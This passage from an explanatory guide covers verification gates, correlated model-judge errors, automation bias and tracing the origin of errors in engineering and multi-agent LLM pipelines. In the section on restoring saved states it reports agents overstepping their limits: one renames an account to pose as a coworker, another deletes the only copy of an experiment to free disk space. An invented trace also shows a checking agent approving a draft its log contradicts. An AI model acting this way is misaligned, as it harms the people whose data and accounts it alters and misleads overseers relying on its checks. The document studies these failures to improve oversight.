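A team that has measured how many errors escape at each stage can work out where another gate would help most. Singh and Pawar provide the most direct evidence, comparing gates at every handoff with a single check at the end. They concluded that when you check matters more than whether you check. Their first gate produced nearly all the benefit, though some of its advantage came from how they set up the comparison.

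### One check at the end or a gate at every handoff

Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the source of the Boeing example, has a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer working in sequence. They ran it on 140 financial questions and planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output, two or three per question. They shifted dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

In one experiment, two checkers read each agent's output. GPT-4o had no source documents and could judge only whether a number was plausible. The other checker was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. The last column below comes from a later run with a different model and no gates, and gives the share of wrong numbers still in the text:

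| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Still in the text (later run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the fall in detection to errors becoming harder to recognize as figures turn into calculations and then prose. That explanation fits the first handoff, where detection fell much faster than the number of wrong values. After that, the agents also dropped many of the wrong numbers, leaving fewer for a checker to find. The fall from 72.0% to 50.9% is therefore weaker evidence that errors became harder to recognize than it looks, although the columns aren't strictly comparable because the two runs used different models.

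In the later run, 60.7% of the wrong numbers remained in the final report when there was no check. When the program checked only the final report, 58.4% remained. When it checked every handoff and passed corrections to the next agent, 16.2% remained. Checking every handoff also left 96 of 140 reports free of planted errors, compared with 28 when the program checked only the final report and 26 with no check.

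This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because nobody could correct the errors that the final check detected. Such a check can't lower the number of errors in a report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance. A fairer final check would send the report back for repair. The program still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage of the first experiment, so a final check that allowed repair might have come much closer to matching the gates' results.

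The gates also had the correct values to compare with. This made them fast and accurate (only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct number), but few projects have a list of correct values. If someone on the controller project had had a list that gave the cabinet temperature as 70 °C, the model wouldn't have needed to guess it.

### Do three gates multiply?

The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar subtract each figure from 100% to get escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, then multiply them to predict how many errors get past all three:

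0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

In the paper's results, at least one of the three gates caught 76.9% of the errors. The other 23.1%, or 80 errors, passed all three, more than twice the predicted total of about 37.

The product fails because the gates tended to miss the same errors. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. The later two caught only five of those 85, or 6%, bringing the total caught to 266. All three gates ran the same program against the same reference values. If the program couldn't match a number at the first gate, perhaps because of its units or rounding, it usually couldn't match it later either.

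The published rates are also shares of all 346 errors, not of the errors that reached each gate. By the third gate, 24.6% of the wrong numbers were still in the text, so catching 10.7% of the original errors there means catching up to 43% of those that remained. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten errors had become impossible to find.

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate. In their experiment every error entered just before that gate, so it had a chance to catch them all, but an analyst's own mistake would never have passed through it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models the more usual case, in which every step can add an error. If each step has a 10% chance of adding one and nobody checks, 41% of outputs are wrong after five steps and 93% after 25. If each step also catches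 60% of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong outputs levels off at about 16%. Both results are calculated rather than measured and assume independent errors, but they are a good reason not to rely on one early gate in a long pipeline.

### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

The usual argument for early checks is that errors cost far more to fix when they are found late. Most versions of this claim go back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Its curve for large projects shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery. McConnell, in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, reports that a later paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio put the cost of late correction at 50 to 200 times the early cost. McConnell (2001) cites a much smaller ratio from Hughes Aircraft,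 where correcting a requirements defect took ten times as much effort during system testing as during requirements analysis.

NASA's version, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), covers hardware as well as software. It estimates costs for projects such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. A requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix in the requirements phase costs an estimated 3–8 units in design, 7–16 in manufacturing, 21–78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. One of the paper's three estimating methods uses a hypothetical project, so not all of the figures reflect actual spending.

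Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found the evidence for the claim thin. The data behind Boehm's curve can no longer be checked, and it is unclear whether "cost" means effort or money in two of its four sources. They also traced nine entries that the NASA paper cites as studies of error costs. Only Boehm's used real project data, and five were fictitious examples or pen-and-paper exercises.

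They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using developers' own time logs. The median time to fix a requirements error was 13 minutes at the requirements review, 10 in unit testing (tests of single components), 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes at the review and at least 126 in system testing. Times varied so much that these increases weren't statistically distinguishable, and none was close to a hundredfold.

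But this doesn't mean that the controller team can safely wait. Menzies and colleagues measured minutes of work before delivery and had no data on what happened afterwards. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method designed to remove defects early. They were also software projects, and a line of code is as easy to change late in a project as early, but a team can't edit 200 heat sinks it has already bought.

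The studies are therefore compatible. Late fixes are expensive when someone has bought, built, shipped or signed something in the meantime, and much less expensive when the work is still text. A team should estimate the cost of its own late fixes instead of using a multiplier from elsewhere.

### Ranking the handoffs

Whether a handoff is worth a check depends on three things. The first is how much harm a false statement could do if it passes. The second is whether the statement could become hard to check afterward because it exists only inside a calculation or a sentence. The third is whether the next stage could do something that nobody can undo, such as spending money.

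For the controller, the handoffs look like this:

| Handoff | Consequence of passing 55 °C | Form afterwards | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to design | Every later stage relies on it | "3 °C per watt" | Very little |
| Design to ordering | The wrong chip and heat sink | Part numbers on an order | The purchase |
| Testing to safety argument | A false claim of safety | "Works at its maximum operating temperature" | Little, until someone relies on it |
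| Safety argument to installation | The pumps stop | A sealed box at the site | The installation, and any harm |

The natural places for gates are the first handoff and ordering. The first handoff does the most to make an error hard to check. Anyone can ask whether a cabinet stays below 55 °C, but hardly anyone would recognize "3 °C per watt" as a claim about the desert. Ordering is the first step that is expensive to reverse. An error does the most harm at installation, so that step deserves a gate too if enough errors still reach it.

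Handoffs that only tidy up the text are the lowest priority for checks. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, detection hardly changed between the writer and the reviewer, because the reviewer altered very little. Singh and Pawar also suggest checking at two points that their experiments didn't cover. One is where parallel results come together in a branching pipeline. The other is before anything is saved to agents' memory, because every later agent may read it.

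### Choosing a check that adds information

A check that relies only on the information the author had will often miss the author's errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) shows this in a small experiment where models reviewed short programs, each containing one planted bug. Claude found textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, every time. When the bug broke a rule from outside the code, four models reviewing five programs five times each found it in only 57 of 100 reviews.

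One program accepted the code for an external cause of injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. All four models missed this error in all 20 reviews. In another program, someone had swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap and gave the wrong times as the official rule in all five of its reviews, while Gemini caught the swap every time.

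Tests written from the outside rules caught every bug, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because whoever wrote the tests already knew where the bugs were. An accident in an early run is more persuasive. The comments in the programs happened to include the rules, so the reviewing model could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to find out what the model could do without the rules.

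Adding more model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the formula used earlier for several errors in one document, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so using two excellent models doesn't solve the problem. Switching to another kind of automated judge may not solve it either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialized decision models and language models made many of the same mistakes.

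*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) expresses this as a formula. If a verifier would catch a share q of errors when working independently, and its dependence on the author is ρ, it actually catches q(1 − ρ). A reviewer that normally catches 80% of errors catches 40% when ρ is 0.5 and none when ρ is 1. The formula is a modeling assumption, not a measured result, but it describes the 55 °C line well. A second model given the same concept note has no more information about the cabinet's temperature than the first. If both accept 55 °C, the figure may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as basic to using one model to check another.

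A second model is still useful for work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several noted that the AI had opened the authors' code and found problems in it, and one remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have looked. The code added new information to that review, even though the authors had written it.

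Different kinds of check also detect different problems. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an automatic gate based on fixed rules with a model judge on 60 test cases. The two agreed on only 63.3% of them, barely more than expected by chance, because the rules checked structure and the judge checked content. Such low agreement can be a reason to use both.

Here is what the main options would do with the 55 °C line:

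| Check | What it knows about the site | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Script that rejects numbers without a source | Nothing | Stops the line, but can't supply the right figure |
| Second model with the same concept note | Nothing | Passes the line |
| Someone who works at the site | How hot the cabinet gets | Stops the line, if asked about the cabinet |
| Chamber test at 55 °C | Nothing | Passes the controller |
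| Controller running in the closed cabinet in July | The real conditions | Stops the controller, after the team has built it |

The script takes almost no effort to run and is as consistent on the last line as on the first, so it makes sense to run it first and have the expert review only the lines it rejects. A physical test is the most convincing check but usually comes last. Measuring the site instead of the product takes little effort and can be done earlier. For example, a thermometer can record the temperature in the cabinet before the controller is built. For code, the equivalent is a test written from the requirement by someone who hasn't seen the program.

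### Reviewers who trust the draft

An expert who reads the model's answer first may catch fewer errors than expected. People tend to follow automated advice even when there is evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The most detailed experiments come from medicine, so the size of the effect may differ in engineering.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated and wrong fairly often, the study measures how people respond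 to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

Training doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the group for whom three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors than in the group whose suggestions were all correct. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap is the loss of good advice. But a separate study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people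 achieved on their own.

That paper also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking the model to explain itself can increase over-reliance, and reduces it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer does reduce over-reliance.

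For the controller, the gate could begin with a question the reviewer answers in writing before opening the draft: "What is the highest air temperature in the cabinet, and how do you know?" A reviewer who writes "no idea" has already found the problem, but would probably have accepted "55 °C" if they had read it in a tidy list. It also makes sense to put the reviewer's name on the answer, since automation bias seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

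A team can measure over-reliance on AI in its own reviews by planting errors in the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes counting the cases in which someone answered correctly at first, then changed their answer after seeing a wrong AI output. This separates over-reliance from lack of knowledge, which a simple count of missed errors can't do.

### When to stop the work, and when to stop adding gates

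A gate needs a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens when a check fails. Otherwise the finding can go unused, like the contradictory evidence that agents in failed runs received but mostly didn't use. Even when the correction is clear, the repair can be incomplete. In 87 of the 266 cases that Singh and Pawar's gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong number but never put the right one in. A person or program should therefore check the item again after the repair, before it moves to the next stage.

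The rule also has to say who may override the gate, and the exception should go on record under that person's name.

The decision to add another gate, or to pay for a better one, is a matter of comparing costs. In Anand and Singh's model, the more expensive of two checks is worth using if

κ₂ − κ₁ ≤ λ(1 − g)μ(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

The left side is the extra cost of the better check. On the right, λ is the cost of an error that gets through, μ is the chance that the incoming work contains one, and ρ₂ − ρ₁ is the extra share of errors that the better check catches. The factor 1 − g allows for new errors at the next stage, which would spoil the result anyway. If there is no existing check, κ₁ and ρ₁ are zero.

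The value of μ changes after every gate. Once an early gate has removed most errors, a later one has fewer left to find, and those may be the hardest to catch.

### Two gates for the 55 °C figure

Suppose the controller team can run only two gates. Gate A comes between requirements and design. Somebody must confirm each figure that describes the site by checking a source or calling the site. If they can't confirm a figure, they mark it TBD and name someone to resolve it, so the design team can start on everything else.

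Gate B comes just before the heat sink order. The person placing the order compares the air temperature in the thermal calculation with readings taken inside the cabinet last summer. If there are no readings, someone leaves a temperature logger in the closed cabinet through the hottest weeks. They don't place the order while the temperature in the calculation is still TBD or assumed.

The second gate uses measurements because a telephone call can produce a wrong answer. If someone asks the site manager how hot it gets, the manager might say "48 degrees", meaning the outdoor air rather than the air in the cabinet. That is below 55 °C, so the line would pass Gate A with a named source, but the cabinet readings would still reveal the error.

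To estimate the benefit, suppose that a requirements draft contains, on average, two false figures about the site. Gate A costs $1,500 and stops 75% of them. Gate B costs $4,000 and stops 60% of those that reach it. Correcting a figure costs $500 at Gate A and $3,000 at Gate B, where the team has to redo the thermal design. An error that reaches the site costs $60,000 in new parts, travel and stopped pumps. These numbers are invented, but the ratios between the three correction costs (1 to 6 to 120) fall within NASA's ranges.

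With both gates, the expected number of escapes is 2 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.2, or one error in every five projects. The table adds up the average cost per project:

| Gates | Running the gates | Early corrections | Errors reaching the site | Cost at the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 2.0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| A only | $1,500 | $750 | 0.5 | $30,000 | $32,250 |
| B only | $4,000 | $3,600 | 0.8 | $48,000 | $55,600 |
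| A and B | $5,500 | $1,650 | 0.2 | $12,000 | $19,150 |
| A and B, mostly missing the same errors | $5,500 | $840 | 0.47 | $28,200 | $34,540 |

The last row assumes that Gate B catches only 6% of what Gate A missed, as the later gates did in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. Two gates then cost more than Gate A alone. Gate B could catch this little if it consisted of phoning the same site manager again and getting the same answer, "48 degrees".

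Catching an error at Gate B instead of at the site saves $57,000, and an average of 0.5 errors reach the gate. The gate costs $4,000, so it has to catch at least 4,000 ÷ (0.5 × 57,000) = 14% of those errors to pay for itself. A check that uses measured cabinet temperatures should easily catch more than that.

A third gate could be a July trial of the finished controller in the closed cabinet. With Gates A and B working as assumed, the remaining errors cost $12,000 per project on average, so a $15,000 trial wouldn't pay for itself even if it caught every one. This depends heavily on how many false figures Gate A stops. If it stopped only 25%, as the ordinary requirements review did in the earlier seeding example, 0.6 errors per project would get past both gates and cost $36,000. The trial would then probably be worth the money.

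The calculation also includes only financial losses. If the pumps supply a town's drinking water, $60,000 understates the harm of a failure, and the team should run the trial anyway.

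## Finding the origin of an error and repairing what depends on it

Suppose the 55 °C figure gets past every gate and the pumps stop on a July afternoon. An identical replacement controller would get them running again, but only until the next hot day. A lasting repair means finding where the error began and what else depends on it, in this order:

1. Preserve the records.
2. State the wrong result exactly.
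3. Walk back from it to the earliest item that nothing supports.
4. Test the suspected origin by correcting it and running the work again.
5. Walk forward from the origin to everything derived from it.
6. Repair and retest those items, and reopen the decisions that relied on them.

### Preserving the records and stating the problem

The first attempt at a repair often destroys evidence. Restarting the controller may clear its memory, and an agent told to fix the requirements may overwrite the draft. So before anyone changes anything, somebody should copy the prompts, model outputs, document versions and device logs, and set the failed controller aside. Pausing open orders for parts also makes sense.

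The step that caused a failure is easier to find when the log includes the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected complete logs of 220 failed agent runs, a set they call TraceElephant, and had models look for the step that caused each failure. Their best log-reading method found it 30% of the time with the complete log and 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

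"The controller overheats" is too vague to work from. A better statement is: "At 15:10 on 14 July the chip reached 115 °C, 15 degrees over its limit, and the controller stopped. A separate thermometer showed 70 °C in the cabinet." Each number gives the team something specific to investigate. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for agents. It starts from a user's complaint and records what was wrong and what the user expected before looking for a cause.

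### Walking back from the symptom

At each item, the team checks whether the inputs are right and whether the result follows from them. If an input is wrong, they move to the item that supplied it. If the inputs are right but the result is wrong, or if nothing supports the result, the error entered at that item.

The chip was 45 °C hotter than the air, as expected from a heat sink rated at 3 °C per watt with a 15-watt load. The heat sink order matches the thermal calculation, and the division in that calculation is correct. Of the calculation's three inputs, the 100 °C limit matches the datasheet and the 15 watts matches a measurement, but the 55 °C air temperature comes from requirement R12. R12 came from the model's draft, and the trace ends there because the prompt for that draft contains no temperature.

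The first obvious mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used models to sort 6,967 agent mistakes into fresh ones and ones that followed from an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejected, were the most common type, but only 35% of them were fresh, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. An investigation can therefore start at a rejected command, but it should also check the steps that led to it.

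Tracing an error back can also lead to an omission, such as a failure to call the site, which is why Jiang and colleagues include missing actions among the possible root causes. Some failures have no single origin. In about 43% of the failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures*, problems built up gradually, without a turning point.

### Earliest error, decisive error and responsibility

People who agree on every fact in a log can still disagree about where the run went wrong. Suppose agents had done the controller work and left this invented trace:

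| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The drafting agent gives the supply voltage as 12 V, although the concept note has 24 V |
| 2 | The drafting agent writes "up to 55 °C" with no source |
| 3 | The design agent notices the wrong voltage and corrects it |
| 4 | The checking agent, told to compare the draft with the site's log, opens the log, which shows 70 °C, and approves the draft |
| 5 | The design agent correctly calculates 3 °C per watt |
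| 6 | The ordering agent buys the heat sink |

The earliest error, the voltage at step 1, did no harm. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, which here is the temperature at step 2. Chen and colleagues would choose step 4, because they blame a checker that failed to catch a mistake while the run could still recover.

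Responsibility is a separate matter and may lie with whoever let an agent buy parts without a person's approval. For the repair, step 2 shows which figure to correct, and step 4 shows which gate to improve.

These differences affect the data researchers use to test automated methods. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the collection that Wang and colleagues later annotated, by having three experts label the responsible agent and decisive step in 184 failed runs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of those labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one.

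The software around the agents can also be at fault. Wang and colleagues report that in 21 of the 25 Who&When runs where this software issued an answer that no agent had written, the labels list an agent other than the orchestrator as the source of the error.

An investigator may find the origin of an error well into a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that the critical errors in its collection often came in the middle or later part of a run, because the agents first spent a long time gathering information.

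### How well models find the faulty step

The three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs in Who&When, so there is an obvious case for giving the job to a model. In the first tests, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of runs with one method and the right step in 14.2% with another. When it read a whole log at once, it found the right step in short runs less often than random guessing would have.

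Methods have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps along the map in both directions. In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. The table retrieved at step 12 was correct, but at step 16 an agent left out *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the origin of the error.

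Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, instead train a small classifier on the wording of steps in labelled failures. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested 13 general models on 443 runs that ended in plausible but wrong answers. The table gives the best results from these studies for finding the exact step:

| Failed runs | How the errors arose | Method | Right step |
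|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Naturally | GPT-4o, 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Naturally | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Naturally | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| AgentHallu | Naturally | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |
| Software engineering, from *Locating Hidden Failures* | Naturally | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Computer use, from *Locating Hidden Failures* | Naturally | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |

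The two results from *Locating Hidden Failures* concern the first mistake, which may not be the decisive one. The 52.7% may not be the highest result on Who&When, because Jiang and colleagues and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also report beating the methods they compared with there.

The 90.9% comes from planted errors, which are much easier to find. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels very reliable, but it also leaves traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple classifier that scored each step's reasoning in isolation, so it could not check a claim against the rest of the run. In the two systems that record reasoning, it still found the planted error 95–100% of the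 time.

In one of those systems, the log contained no reasoning after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on the labels did as well, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. A team choosing a tool should therefore ask for its results on natural failures.

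The AgentHallu figures have the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues discarded runs on which four models already agreed, so the remaining ones are harder than usual. Tool misuse was the hardest kind of error to locate, with five commercial models averaging only 11.6%. GPT-5 found the step responsible for the error in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Human labellers initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time.

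The stronger models released since these tests may not help much on their own. With a simple prompt containing the whole Who&When log, GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 17.9% of runs, so most of the improvement to 52.7% came from the method. The difference is much smaller when any answer within three steps counts as correct, with 68.5% for the simple prompt and 71.7% for the method. For someone who intends to read the log anyway, a simple prompt is probably a good way to decide where to start.

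Models are also more useful for analyzing many failures together than for diagnosing any single one. In one system, all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That is enough to decide which handoff needs a better gate.

### Correcting the suspected step and rerunning

A team can read the log to identify a likely origin of the error, then test that suspicion with a rerun. They correct the suspected item, leave everything before it unchanged and repeat the work after it. If the failure disappears with the correction but still occurs when they repeat the same work without it, they have probably found the origin.

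Ma and colleagues automated this for teams of agents. Their system edits a plan or an instruction at the suspected step and reruns the rest three times. They call a suspicion validated if at least two reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns but got little further. In 99 tests on Who&When questions, they validated 16 suspicions, partially validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, usually because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the edit. For example, one agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for it. After the researchers added that tool and improved PDF handling, the agents could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

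Rerunning also improved accuracy slightly on TraceElephant, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures. More importantly, a rerun can show that a suspicion is wrong. In one case, the suspected problem was that an agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened it, and telling it to open the file changed nothing.

A single rerun isn't enough to confirm a correction, because results vary between attempts. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if retried without changes. A useless correction would then appear to work in 30% of single reruns, and would pass a rule requiring at least two successes in three reruns 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Ma and colleagues' rule doesn't compare edited reruns with unedited ones, so some of their validated suspicions may be due to luck.

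The remedy is to rerun the work several times with and without the correction. If all three corrected runs succeed and all three uncorrected runs fail, a split that uneven could still happen about 10% of the time even if the correction had no effect. If nine of ten corrected runs succeed and only three of ten uncorrected runs do, that probability falls to about 2%.

The thermal calculation gives the same answer every time, so the team needs to rerun it only once. The team can then put the failed controller in a chamber at 70 °C, where its chip should reach 115 °C again, and repeat the test with a larger heat sink. If the controller still stops, there is a second error.

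A successful rerun doesn't prove that the corrected item was the origin. Fitting a larger heat sink would also have kept the pumps running, but R12 and the code that rejects high temperature readings would still be wrong.

### Walking forward from the 55 °C figure

Engineers use change-impact analysis to find what a correction affects. They start at the corrected item and follow its trace links and provenance records forward to the items that used it, then check whether the new value would change each one. If it would, they add that item to the repair list and follow its links too. If not, they record why and stop there, since otherwise the list would soon include most of the project.

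For the controller, the list might look like this:

| Item | Effect of changing 55 °C to 70 °C | Action |
|---|---|---|
| R12, operating temperature | 70 °C, with the site's log as its source | Correct |
| Chip's limit of 100 °C | None; it comes from the datasheet | Leave |
| Heat sink limit | 2 °C per watt instead of 3 | Recompute, then replace the heat sink |
| Choice of the cheaper chip | The 125 °C version could keep the old heat sink | Reopen the decision |
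| Code that rejects readings above 55 °C | It discards real temperatures | Rewrite, then retest with July's readings |
| Test that expects the software to reject 60 °C | It enforces the error | Withdraw and replace |
| Report of the chamber test at 55 °C | Still accurate, but it doesn't cover the site | Keep, and retest at 70 °C |
| Measured power of 15 watts | Chips can use more power when hot | Measure again during the new test |
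| Monthly temperature summaries from the controller | They leave out every reading above 55 °C | Withdraw |
| "Works at its maximum operating temperature" in the safety argument | Nobody has tested this at 70 °C | Withdraw until the new test passes |
| Dust protection | None | Leave |

The monthly summaries are the easiest item to overlook and could do the most damage. They show the cabinet never getting hotter than 55 °C, so someone who checked R12 against them would conclude that R12 had been right.

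The team can also use the calculation to find a temporary repair. At 70 °C, the old heat sink keeps the chip within its limit if the chip uses no more than (100 − 70) ÷ 3 = 10 watts. If the pumps can run with a slower chip, the team can change a software setting today and replace the heat sink later.

Some items will have no link to R12, so the team should also search for values derived from the figure, such as "3 °C per watt" and "131 °F". They should ask people what they decided because of the figure, since some decisions may not appear in any document. For example, someone may have rejected a ventilated cabinet as unnecessary.

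Whoever made a decision using the wrong figure should make it again with the correct one, even if the answer stays the same. After the repairs, the team retests the whole controller, because a repair can introduce its own error. For example, a larger heat sink might block the airflow in the cabinet.

### Why going back to a saved state may fail

Restoring a checkpoint, a stored copy of what an agent was working with, may be a quicker repair. It helps if the agent went wrong after the checkpoint was saved and the error has not spread outside the agent. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

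The controller project has the same problem. If the team deletes the draft and gives the model the same concept note again, the model will probably supply another plausible temperature. Someone has to add the site's temperature to the note before the team runs the model again.

Restoring an agent also leaves its effects on the outside world in place. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had a question for a coworker called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. A restored agent would not remember this, but the account would still have the wrong name. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment, and restoring the agent from a checkpoint could not bring that copy back.

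A restored agent may repeat an action, such as a payment. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each request a fixed identifier, so the receiving system ignores duplicates. But a restored agent writes its request again, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new version may differ enough that the identifier no longer matches. Before restoring an agent, the team should list what it has sent, bought, changed or deleted, and deal with each item separately.

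### Correcting copies outside the project

By July, the 55 °C figure may be in the installer's manual, a customer's risk assessment and a slide deck that nobody remembers sending. The team can only ask the people who hold these copies to edit them.

Scientific publishing shows that a public notice alone is a poor way to stop people from relying on an error. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, followed a nutrition trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 because its data were false. Researchers were still citing it as good evidence eleven years later. Of 112 post-retraction citations that Schneider's team could examine in context, 107 (96%) didn't mention the retraction. This one case doesn't seem unusual. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical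 papers cited already retracted work, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

A supplier generally knows who bought its controllers, so it can write to each customer directly. It should therefore reach the people affected more reliably than a journal, which usually doesn't know who has downloaded a paper. The supplier should start with customers who could come to harm, here any site with a hot cabinet, and keep a list of who has replied.

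The notice has to quote the old statement so that people can search for it. It should also give the correct value and explain what the reader needs to do. For example, it could say, "Our documents from March onwards give 55 °C as the maximum temperature at your site. The correct figure is 70 °C. Limit the chip to 10 watts until we replace the heat sink, and please forward this to anyone you sent the manual to."

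The old manual should stay available at its usual address with "withdrawn" on every page and a link to the new one. If the supplier silently replaced it, a customer with a printed copy would have no way to find out that the copy differs from the new manual.

Not every copy needs correcting. A product sheet that reads "tested at 55 °C" is still true, but one that reads "suitable for desert conditions" isn't.

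## Tracing false statements in public decisions

When a company's controller fails, most of the evidence stays in the company's files. Public decisions are easier for outsiders to trace because inspectors, parliaments and courts question the people involved and publish much of what they learn. In the best-documented recent case, a false statement from an AI tool reached a group deciding whether football supporters could attend a match in Birmingham, England. Accounts of the case often get the order of events wrong.

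### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Three weeks earlier, the city council's safety advisory group had decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

Two investigations make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave the home secretary his preliminary findings on 14 January. The other account is the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of the UK Parliament published in February. Together with the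 committee's hearings, they give this order:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | A police officer discusses the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders in a video call that nobody records |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks police for a clearer rationale; the officer emails a summary of the Dutch call to senior colleagues |
| 10 October | A senior officer sends the chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
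| 16 October | Police brief the group orally again, and it decides to bar Maccabi's supporters |
| 23 October | Police submit a written report that mentions a match that never took place |
| 24 October | The group meets to consider the decision afresh, using the report |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without Maccabi's supporters in the stadium |

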